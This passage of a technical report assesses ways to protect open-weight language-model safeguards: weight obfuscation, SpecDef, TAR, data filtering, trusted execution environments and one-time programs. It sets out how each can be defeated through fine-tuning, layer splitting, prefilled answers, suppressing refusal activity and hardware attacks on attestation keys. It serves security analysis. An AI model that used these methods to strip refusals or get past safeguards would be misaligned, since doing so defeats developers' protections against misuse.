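The TEE can remove the mask's effect quickly because the mask follows a simple pattern (it has low rank), so the TEE has to add up the inputs only once. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix and a mask of rank 2, the TEE performs about 3,000 multiplications for each row of inputs, compared with about 590,000 for the full calculation. A completely random mask would hide the weights much better, but removing its effect would take the TEE as long as doing the original calculation.

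### A shared weakness

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined seven published schemes of this kind. They found that all seven use only four operations:

| Operation | What it does to the weights | What an attacker can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Shuffles the columns | Every column |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | The proportions within each column |
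| Sparse mask | Changes a small share of the weights | All the other weights |
| Low-rank mask | Adds a simple pattern | Whatever lies outside the pattern |

Combining these operations adds less protection than it might seem to. Two reorderings in a row amount to one reordering, and a low-rank mask is still a low-rank mask after someone shuffles or rescales it. Zhou and colleagues prove that every efficient combination, however long, can be rewritten as

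(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π,

where *S* is a sparse mask and *L* a low-rank one. An attack that works on this formula therefore works on all such combinations.

The disguise in the example above is weak because it preserves the proportions within each column. The first column changes from 1, 3 to 2, 6, but the second number is still three times the first. In a real network, a column has hundreds of numbers, and their proportions identify it almost uniquely.

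In the study's threat model, the attacker owns the device and can see everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). He can also query the model to collect labelled examples, up to one per cent of the original training data. He succeeds if he builds a copy whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's. Some schemes change the disguise regularly to limit how long attackers can study it, but this gives the attacker several versions of the same matrix to compare.

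The researchers tested five of the schemes and the general formula on four models that classify text or images, with between 86 million and 1.54 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacker's copy for each starting point. In every case, the attacker also trained the copy on the same small set of examples.

| Starting point | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The true weights | 91.1% |
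| Weights recovered from the five schemes | 90.3–90.6% |
| Weights recovered from the general formula | 90.0% |
| The public base model | 62.5% |
| Disguised weights, with no attempt to recover them | 40–41% |

The attack recovers nearly all the accuracy that the disguise was meant to protect. The designers might have thought their schemes were safe because, as the last row shows, simply training the disguised weights works less well than ignoring them and starting from the public model. Most of these results come from a single run per setting, although three repeated runs on one model recovered each part of the disguise almost perfectly.

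The attack relies on a public base model. Companies often fine-tune a published model on private data, which changes the weights only slightly, so the attacker can match each recovered column to the most similar one in the base model. This matching would not be possible if the developer had trained the model from scratch and never published a closely related one. The attacker could still remove a low-rank mask by comparing versions, but the study does not show how much further the attack would get.

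Zhou's group also proposes a stronger disguise, which mixes two original columns into each visible column and mixes the rows as well. On average, the same attack did no better against this disguise than starting from the public base model. But in one test the attack's copy reached 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 per cent from the base model, so some information may still have leaked. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the new disguise and do not claim the disguise is secure in general. The designers of the earlier schemes had also shown that a few obvious attacks failed.

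The new disguise was about as fast as the older ones, but all of them were slow in the prototype. One of the 12 blocks in BERT-Base, a small language model, took 903 milliseconds to process 768 tokens. The graphics processor was computing for only about five of those milliseconds. Most of the rest was spent moving data to and from the TEE and undoing the disguise. Better engineering would probably reduce this overhead a lot, since the TEE part was written in Python.

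*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes a scheme for image-recognition networks that is meant to remove the same weakness. The scheme splits each group of weights into shared and individual parts, adds decoys and shuffles everything. Zheng, Li and Ding report that known attacks on it do no better than random guessing. But in the efficient version, the designer subtracts the same combination of shared parts from every group in a layer, so the differences between groups survive. This subtraction looks very similar to a low-rank mask, though Zhou's group did not test its attacks on this scheme.

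These schemes protect a company's investment, but protecting a safeguard requires more. Zhou assumes an attacker who only watches the calculation, while someone trying to remove a model's refusals could also change the numbers that the graphics processor sends back to the TEE. The schemes also depend on secrets in the TEE staying hidden, and a model that needs a TEE will not run on every machine. If the developer published the correction step so that anyone could run the model, an attacker could use it to recover the original weights.

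### Making fine-tuning break the model

SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, puts the weights into a form that gives the same answers but is very hard to fine-tune. It does not hide the weights and needs no secret hardware.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps, each of which should reduce its errors on the new data. The learning rate controls the size of the steps. If the rate is too high, each step overshoots and the model breaks down. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about one in a million, partly because computers store weights with limited precision. SpecDef is designed to make the model break down even at the lowest rate that would normally work.

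It does this by changing a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, ½), for example, triples the first input and halves the second, so its singular values are 3 and ½. Any matrix θ can be written as

θ = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ,

where *V*ᵀ and *U* rotate or reflect the inputs without stretching them, and Σ contains the singular values. SpecDef chooses a few layers and multiplies their largest singular values by a large number, α. After each of these layers it inserts an extra one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. The two changes cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same apart from rounding.

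A network with a single weight, which multiplies its input by 3, illustrates the effect on training. SpecDef with α = 10,000 replaces this weight with two steps, multiplying by 30,000 and then by 0.0001. The output is the same, but any change to the second number now affects it 30,000 times as much as the same change to the original weight would have.

Suppose the input is 1, the output is too high by 1 and the learning rate is 0.00001. In the original network, one step of ordinary gradient descent lowers the output by 0.00001. In the altered network, the step is 30,000 times as large, so it lowers the second number by 0.3 and changes the output by 0.3 × 30,000 = 9,000. Training methods that adjust their own step sizes overshoot by less, but the 30,000-fold sensitivity remains.

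The theory concerns curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights change. Under favourable conditions, with the fastest possible training method of the usual kind, the guaranteed number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so raising the curvature 10,000-fold raises that number 100-fold. Rosati and colleagues also considered slowing the attacker by starting training in a dead end, but dead ends are rare in large networks and training can escape from them. Another option was to start training further from the attacker's goal, but a trained model is already close to most of what an attacker might want to teach it.

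### How well SpecDef worked

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B after an existing unlearning method had reduced its score on WMDP-Bio to about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that stands in for knowledge about weapons. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning took 20 to 120 steps to raise the score above 60 per cent, depending on the learning rate.

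Rosati's group then applied SpecDef to five layers. With α = 10,000, every attempt at fine-tuning, at all five learning rates they tried, broke the model within about 13 steps on average, leaving it unable to predict ordinary text well. Before any attack, the protected model scored within one percentage point of the original on standard tests, even when α was a billion.

SpecDef was less reliable at protecting refusals. With α = 10,000, some attempts to train the model on harmful answers still succeeded, and α had to reach a million before every attempt failed at every learning rate. A small α could help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, training the model to give harmful answers took 293 steps without protection and an average of 33 with α = 1,000. However, at least one run also damaged the model.

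GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, gave similar results. The attackers used a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices. They reached their target in 193 to 580 steps on the unprotected model. A multiplier of 1,000 did not reliably stop them, but every run failed at 10,000. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of this model takes less than 15 seconds.

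Training methods that account for curvature might be expected to cope better. The most successful of these, Muon, could still train the Llama model when α was 1,000 but failed in every run at 100,000.

SpecDef also limits honest users, because it blocks harmless fine-tuning too. Reducing the precision of the weights, which many people do to run a large model on a small computer, also ruins a protected model. When Rosati and colleagues tried this as a possible attack, the model immediately became unstable.

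### Undoing SpecDef

An attacker who understands SpecDef can reverse it. In the one-weight example, he only has to multiply 30,000 by 0.0001 to get the original weight of 3. He can multiply large matrices together in the same way, because no other operation comes between a stretched layer and the one that corrects it. The researchers admit that an attacker could combine layers this way, and that SpecDef is therefore not secure.

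They did not try to disguise the extra layers, because they had found a more general limit. Let *M* be the largest singular value in a network of *n* layers. Their theorem states that an attacker can reduce it to

*M*^(1/*k*)

by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers. The model still gives the same answers.

Suppose *M* is 10,000 and the attacker chooses *k* = 4. He replaces each stretched layer with four layers that each stretch by no more than 10, since 10⁴ = 10,000. The largest singular value falls from 10,000 to 10, and he adds at most 3*n* layers, which is 96 for a 32-layer network.

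The defender cannot win by choosing a larger *M*. To get the largest singular value down to some manageable level *s*, the attacker needs

*k* = log *M* / log *s*.

If *s* is 10, *k* is 4 when *M* is 10,000 and only 8 when *M* is 100 million, so the defender has to square the stretching to double the size of the attacker's model.

Experimental results were consistent with this. When Rosati's group applied SpecDef with α = 1 billion to one layer of the Llama model, adding three layers made fine-tuning work again, and the model relearned the biology in 30 steps. The group also protected every layer of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, which more than doubled its size. With α = 10 million, the attacker needed a version with about five billion parameters. Graphics memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases are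 a nuisance, but anyone with a good gaming computer could still carry out the attack.

The theorem covers any method that slows fine-tuning by changing singular values. Under fairly standard assumptions, the researchers also show that no other method can raise the curvature without limit while keeping the model's answers the same. They conclude that this approach may help prevent accidents but cannot secure a model against a determined attacker.

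### Training a model to resist attack

Developers can make a model more resistant to tampering if they are willing to change how it behaves. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated attackers.

The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. Training then repeats the following steps, 750 times in the main experiments:

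1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much the simulated attack achieved.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. Adjust them as well to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

Step 3 needs a suitable measure of success. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's errors, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. Making the attacked model's predictions about what comes next as uncertain as possible worked better, because the disruption then lasted for the whole simulated attack.

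Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. After these attacks, the TAR-protected model scored an average of 35 per cent on the biology test, compared with 61 to 66 per cent for models with earlier safeguards and 70.5 per cent for the unprotected model. On similar tests of chemistry and computer security, it scored 27 and 29 per cent, close to the score expected from guessing.

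The protection lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, attackers got harmful answers to 64 per cent of their requests, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary Llama model. The researchers found that TAR was weaker against some learning rates not used in training, and against fine-tuning that changes only a small number of parameters.

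Later tests confirmed this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR as a comparison because two other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. When Rosati's group tested it at a learning rate of one millionth, the model still scored only 31 per cent on biology after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it passed 60 per cent after 66 steps.

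### Ten thousand steps or 126?

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives a model less to relearn from. The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, a record for this kind of test. The researchers listed technical terms and left out any document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed about eight per cent of the documents from the main training data, including many harmless ones. A more careful version of the filter passed the flagged documents to a second, smaller model that classified them by topic. The filtering took less than one per cent of the computation needed for training.

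Filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the models' scores on dangerous biology did not rise. Training on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, so a user could remove that safeguard by accident.

The retest by Rosati and colleagues gave a much less impressive result. It counted how many steps each model needed to reach 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio:

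| Model | Score before the attack | Steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprotected | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model | 41% | Not reached after 510 | 126 |
| SpecDef (α = 10,000) | 20% | Model broke down after 10 | Model broke down after 10 |

At the higher learning rate, the filtered model's apparent lack of knowledge disappeared about 80 times sooner than expected from the 10,000-step figure, although the two experiments did not measure quite the same thing.

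One difference is the learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate, 0.00002, for all their main attacks. This lies between the two rates in the table, where the result varies widely with the rate. At 0.00001, the filtered model had reached only 48 per cent after 510 steps, whereas at 0.00003 it reached the target in a quarter of the time. A real attacker can try several rates and keep the best result, so a safeguard has to withstand all of them.

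The tests of knowledge also differed. O'Brien's group found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version, they hid the choices from the model and measured how likely it considered each one. The retest gives scores on WMDP-Bio and a target of 60 per cent. If it used the full set of questions, some of the improvement may have come from learning how to take the test.

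There is some reason to suspect that the filtered model learned to spot the right kind of answer, though it may have learned a lot of biology very quickly. It already scored 41 per cent before the attack, well above guessing. After 126 steps it reached 62 per cent, overtaking its unfiltered twin, which was trained on all the biology but scored only about 50 per cent because O'Brien's group stopped training at that level.

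Finally, step counts from separate experiments are only a rough guide to how much training an attack takes, because the number of tokens in a step can vary. In O'Brien's attacks, each step covered up to 32,768 tokens.

The retest shows that 10,000 steps is not a general measure of how long a filtered model will resist. It also gives some support for filtering, because the filtered model took longer than the TAR model to reach the target at both rates. The comparison with the unprotected Llama model is less fair because Llama was more capable to begin with.

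Filtering has failed in other settings too. O'Brien's group found that none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and put the relevant scientific text in the prompt. They also tried training on deliberately false biology, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and others in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss, and they suggest that success may depend on details that developers rarely publish. They also report that filtering does not work well for narrow scientific topics. It is unclear whether filtering could separate attacking computer systems from defending them, because both need much the same knowledge.

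### Tampering without training

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested two methods that need fewer resources than fine-tuning and that anyone running a model at home can use. In the first, the attacker gives the model malicious standing instructions and writes the beginning of its answer. The second suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing.

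The tests covered three fairly small models, the largest of which was Qwen3.5-9B. SafeLM-1.7B had learned about safety during its main training, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B had a safeguard intended to make it self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. Both methods substantially increased the rate of harmful answers, even in models whose safeguards were meant to survive fine-tuning.

This is a serious problem for any protection that preserves behaviour. SpecDef does not change the model's answers, so a prompt that gets past the model's refusals before protection will still do so afterwards. TAR's designers also excluded such prompts from the attacks they set out to stop. A filtered model is better protected because it may lack the information to answer even if it agrees to help. The rate of harmful answers does not show whether those answers would help a criminal.

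### How removal costs fall over time

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues on their filtered models took 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $100 to $200 at $3 to $6 an hour. The retest suggests that a shorter attack with a better learning rate might be enough.

Computing also gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year. If both trends continue, the cost of training a model to a given standard falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The second estimate is much less certain, because better methods tend to arrive in occasional jumps.

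If costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, a safeguard that has to stay beyond a budget *B* for *y* years must initially cost more than

*B* × *r*ʸ

to remove. To keep out someone with $10,000 for three years, removal would have to cost about $27,000 today if only hardware improves, and about $740,000 at the faster rate. The lower figure is more than 130 times the cost of O'Brien's attack, and the higher one is at least 3,700 times. The lower figure probably suits fine-tuning better, since the published weights do not change and the attacker gains mainly from cheaper hardware. But people also discover better ways to fine-tune, so the true figure is likely to be somewhere in between.

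Larger models would cost more to attack, because each training step takes more computation. Suppose the cost of removal grows with the number of parameters, *N*, according to

*C* = $200 × (*N* / 7 billion)ᵃ.

A model with 700 billion parameters would need an exponent *a* of about 1.07 to reach $27,000, and about 1.8 to reach $740,000. If a larger model needed the same number of steps, *a* would be close to 1. That would almost meet the lower target, but the higher one would require the larger model to withstand about 37 times as many steps. Larger models usually learn from fewer examples, which suggests they might need fewer steps.

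An attacker never needs to spend more on removing a safeguard than it would cost to train a replacement model, and that training cost falls at the faster rate. If a model costs $100 million to train today, an equally good one would cost about $1.3 million to train in three years and less than $80,000 in five. A safeguard that always cost $10 million to remove would make no difference to an attacker after the second year, because training a replacement would cost less.

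## Can secure hardware do what software cannot?

Most of the protections described so far have to work on a machine that the attacker fully controls. Secure hardware adds a component that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In theory, a very simple component of this kind can do things that software alone cannot. Commercial chips are much more complicated, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from them, including in 2025 with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

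### Programs that run only once

Software cannot limit how often someone runs it, because the user can keep a copy and start again. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) showed that a little hardware can impose such a limit. A one-time program gives the correct output for one input the user chooses and then stops working, and the user learns nothing else about the program. The formal definition resembles virtual black-box obfuscation, except that the simulator can query the original program only once.

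The hardware is a tiny memory device that holds two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The user chooses 0 or 1, receives the matching key and can never get the other.

The software part starts from Andrew Yao's garbled circuits of 1986. The developer writes the program as a circuit and picks two random keys for every wire, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. The developer then turns each gate into a table of four encrypted entries. A user who has one key for each of the gate's two inputs can decrypt only one entry, which contains the correct key for the gate's output. The user can work through the whole circuit this way without learning which bits the intermediate keys stand for. The memory devices supply only one key per input bit, so the user can run the circuit on only one input.

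Garbled circuits alone are secure only if the user follows the protocol, so Goldwasser and colleagues strengthened them against users who deviate from it. Their method works for any program that runs in polynomial time, if one-way functions exist. It can also allow a fixed number of runs instead of one.

The hardware has to guarantee only two things:

- Memory that the device never reads does not leak. Anything it does read may leak immediately.
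- Nobody can reset the single bit that records whether the device has already given out a key. Anyone may read this bit.

Goldwasser and colleagues compare this with an older idea, a shielded processor that decrypts and runs an encrypted program. The processor uses its secret key at every step, so if it leaks even a little of what it is working on, an attacker can get the key and the protection fails. The memory device, by contrast, never accesses the key that the user did not choose.

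Limiting the number of runs would also limit the search for jailbreaks, which even perfect obfuscation does not, although many owners could pool their attempts. But a one-time program for a language model would be far too large. A model with eight billion parameters performs roughly eight billion multiplications per token. If each multiplication takes 100 gates and each gate's table takes 64 bytes, a single token needs about 51 terabytes of tables, and the user cannot reuse them for the next token. The blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022) also says the memory devices the theory requires do not exist, and describes an attempt to build one-time programs from the secure hardware already in phones and cloud services.

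### Encrypted weights that open only inside a chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is closer to the shielded processor. It is now a standard feature of server chips and lets customers rent a computer without trusting its operator. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. In the cloud, these might be Microsoft, Intel and a customer.

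A developer could use the same features to distribute a model:

1. The developer publishes the encrypted weights, along with a program that can run them.
2. The user starts the program inside a TEE, which stops the operating system and all other software from reading or changing the program's memory.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the program's code and signs a report containing it. This step, known as remote attestation, shows that a genuine chip is running exactly that program.
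4. The developer's server checks the signature, the hash and whether the chip has the latest security fixes.
5. If everything is in order, the server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

When the model runs inside a trusted execution environment, the user can send prompts and read answers but cannot see the weights. Unless someone breaks the environment's protection, even the simple wrapper from the first section becomes secure, because the filter and the model sit together in protected memory. The user cannot delete the filter, fine-tune the model or alter its intermediate values. The program could also prevent the user from writing the beginning of the model's answer.

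Ordinary TEEs are too small and slow for a whole language model, but newer graphics processors have their own protection. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's H100 with "confidential computing" shipped in 2023, and Google announced cloud machines that use it in May 2025. With these machines, the developer needs two attestations, one from the main processor and one from the graphics processor. In *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security company CENSUS tested whether Google's early machines could provide both consistently.

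This kind of protection should slow a model only slightly, because the graphics processor still computes on unencrypted numbers. The extra work is mainly encrypting the data that passes between the two processors. The 16 gigabytes of an eight-billion-parameter model have to be transferred only once, which takes four seconds at an assumed four gigabytes a second. After that, a prompt of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes. Small models would slow down proportionately more, since they spend more of their time exchanging data and commands, but the slowdown should still be trivial compared with the factor of 10,000 for homomorphic encryption.

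### Models in phone apps

Encryption without a TEE protects a model only until someone runs it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) showed this in a study of 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. Of these, 1,468 ran machine-learning models on the phone, for purposes such as recognising faces and reading bank cards. In 602 of those 1,468 apps (41 per cent), the models were unencrypted, and anyone who unpacked the app could take them.

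The researchers then tried to extract encrypted models by running 82 of the other apps and looking for the decrypted model in the phone's memory. They managed to trigger the machine-learning function in 29 and extracted models from 18 of those, or 62 per cent (the paper gives 66). Many apps use the same bought-in models, so these 18 extractions affected 347 apps. The researchers deliberately used a simple attack, so a more skilled attacker would probably have done better. They also favoured popular models when choosing Chinese apps, so the percentage may not hold for apps in general.

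Some companies had tried harder, for example by encrypting a model several times. This did not help, because the app still had to decrypt the model before using it. A later study, *DEMISTIFY*, also found that models in apps were not protected well enough.

### Blu-ray keys in a secure enclave

After hackers took the first Blu-ray keys from the memory of software players, the film industry turned to hardware for its 4K discs. The only player it licensed for PCs, CyberLink's PowerDVD, had to keep the keys in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE built into many Intel processors. CyberLink's server sent the keys only after attestation, much as a developer's server would release the key to a model.

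van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SGX.Fail*, obtained the keys anyway. They used a known flaw to extract the attestation key from an Intel chip that lacked the relevant security fix. With it they could sign a false report stating that PowerDVD's code was running inside SGX. The report looked genuine, so CyberLink's server sent the disc keys to a program running outside SGX. The researchers then played an unmodified 4K disc on a Linux computer with no SGX support.

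The server could have refused, because the report showed that the chip was out of date, but CyberLink accepted such chips to avoid losing customers. SGX fixes reach users through motherboard makers, and van Schaik and colleagues found that after a flaw became public, these companies took about 52 days to publish updates for half of their products. Users then usually had to install the update themselves. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* predicted that PowerDVD would go on trusting unpatched machines.

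A model developer would also have to choose between excluding honest users for weeks and sending the key to machines with a known flaw. The researchers advised CyberLink to give small groups of users different keys, so that it could revoke a leaked key and protect future films. That would do little to protect a model, because every user's key decrypts the same weights.

The researchers' other case shows that even a prompt response can come too late. Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, stored one master key in the SGX enclave of every participating computer. A flaw in some Intel chips became public in August 2022, and the network stopped accepting new computers in October, soon after the researchers reported the problem. But anyone who had already joined with a vulnerable computer had an encrypted copy of the master key on disk, and could later extract the key without contacting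 the network and read every past transaction. A customer who keeps an encrypted model and its sealed key could likewise wait for someone to discover a flaw in the customer's chip.

### The hardware attacks of 2025

Updates can fix many flaws of this kind. Three attacks that researchers announced in 2025 are harder to counter because they exploit the way server chips encrypt their memory.

| Attack | Research groups | Protection broken | Type of memory | Equipment |
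|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |

All three use a small device between the processor and a memory module, so the attacker has to open the machine. KU Leuven describes the access that Battering RAM needs as limited, and says the attack works despite the fixes Intel and AMD made after BadRAM, an earlier attack by its researchers. SecurityWeek says the equipment for BadRAM costs $10. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports that WireTap extracts cryptographic keys by monitoring memory traffic. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, both attacks defeat attestation as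 well as secrecy.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this to current chips. They note that earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with ordinary hobby tools. The set-up recovered an attestation key from an Intel server with every available security fix, so a developer who refused outdated machines would have been no safer. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

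Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running a language-model application with no protection. They did not have to break into the graphics processor, because the main processor's attestation key let them present an attestation from a different computer's graphics processor as their own. They did not use this to steal a model, but a developer's server that relied on these checks would have sent them the decryption key.

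The underlying weakness is that the same data in the same place always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise values he has seen before. Intel's earlier design for PCs avoided this, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, too little for even a 16-gigabyte model. The newer design protects up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues see the weaker encryption as a trade-off for that increase.

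Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server chips and the Xeon 6 as affected, and says its protection still does not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in existing chips.

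### Does the need for physical access matter?

In a data centre, it is reasonable for manufacturers to exclude physical attacks from what their hardware protects against. The customer wants protection from other customers and from the operator's software, and locks and guards can keep most people away from the hardware. With a released model, the attacker owns the machine and can take as long as he likes to open it, so the manufacturers' exclusion applies to him.

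The skill these attacks require is a better objection, but it protects consoles more than models. Most people lack the equipment and experience to carry out any of the attacks, even with a published method. Breaking one Xbox One does not open the others, but one person who extracts a model's weights can upload them for everyone else to run on ordinary hardware.

Suppose a suitable server, the attack equipment and a year of expert work cost $1 million in total. This is 1% of the cost of training a $100 million model, so ρ is 0.01. It is also about 5,000 times the cost of the hostile fine-tuning that O'Brien's group tried on its filtered models. Getting the first copy out of secure hardware would therefore cost much more than fine-tuning an unprotected model, but each later copy would cost only as much as a download.

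The risk also depends on how many people receive the model. If each of *N* customers independently has a probability *p* of extracting the weights and sharing them, the developer can keep the chance of a leak below a limit *q* only if

*N* < log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − *p*).

If *p* is one in 1,000 and *q* is five per cent, the developer can supply 51 customers, whereas an ordinary open release may have millions.

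The defences that Chuang and colleagues recommend for existing chips also work by restricting who can take part. One checks that a chip is in a secure data centre before it receives any secrets, and another accepts only particular chips in places known to be safe. Several blockchain projects have begun to use them. A developer could use these defences, along with inspections and a contract, for a bank or a hospital that needs a proprietary model on its own premises. Neither defence works for a model that strangers can download and run at home.

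### Is it still an open-weight release?

An encrypted model that runs only on approved chips is not an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot read the weights even if anyone can download the file. It resembles what Cheng and colleagues call open access, which they compare to distributing a compiled program that people can run but not study.

Users would keep some advantages. A hospital could process patient records without sending them to the developer, and nobody could change the model without the hospital knowing. Once the key arrived, the model could work without an internet connection.

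But as with an obfuscated model, users could not fine-tune a model inside a TEE, and researchers could not inspect its weights. Users also could not compress it for a smaller computer or convert it to run on another manufacturer's chips. The developer could offer fine-tuning inside the TEE and inspect the result before allowing its use, but that would need a reliable way to detect harmful changes, and the developer would decide which changes to allow.

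Users would also depend on the developer's key server and on the chip maker. Buyers of 4K discs have already had this problem. According to the Chaos Computer Club's *Full AACSess*, playing one legally on a PC required Windows 10 and an Intel processor from the seventh to the tenth generation. Intel then dropped SGX, which playback needed, from its PC processors starting with the eleventh generation, so people who bought a newer PC could not use it to play discs they had paid for. Campaigners for the Day Against DRM object more generally, in *Intel SGX proves Blu-ray DRM is defective by design*, that SGX puts part of a computer off-limits to its owner.

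This dependence has one advantage for safety. If the developer found a serious fault in the model, it could stop sending keys to new machines. It could also require existing machines to fetch a new key every month, which would let it withdraw the model in almost the same way that OpenAI withdrew its faulty update of GPT-4o. But this requirement would also stop the model from working for anyone who stayed offline for more than a month, and the developer would still have no control over weights that someone had already extracted.
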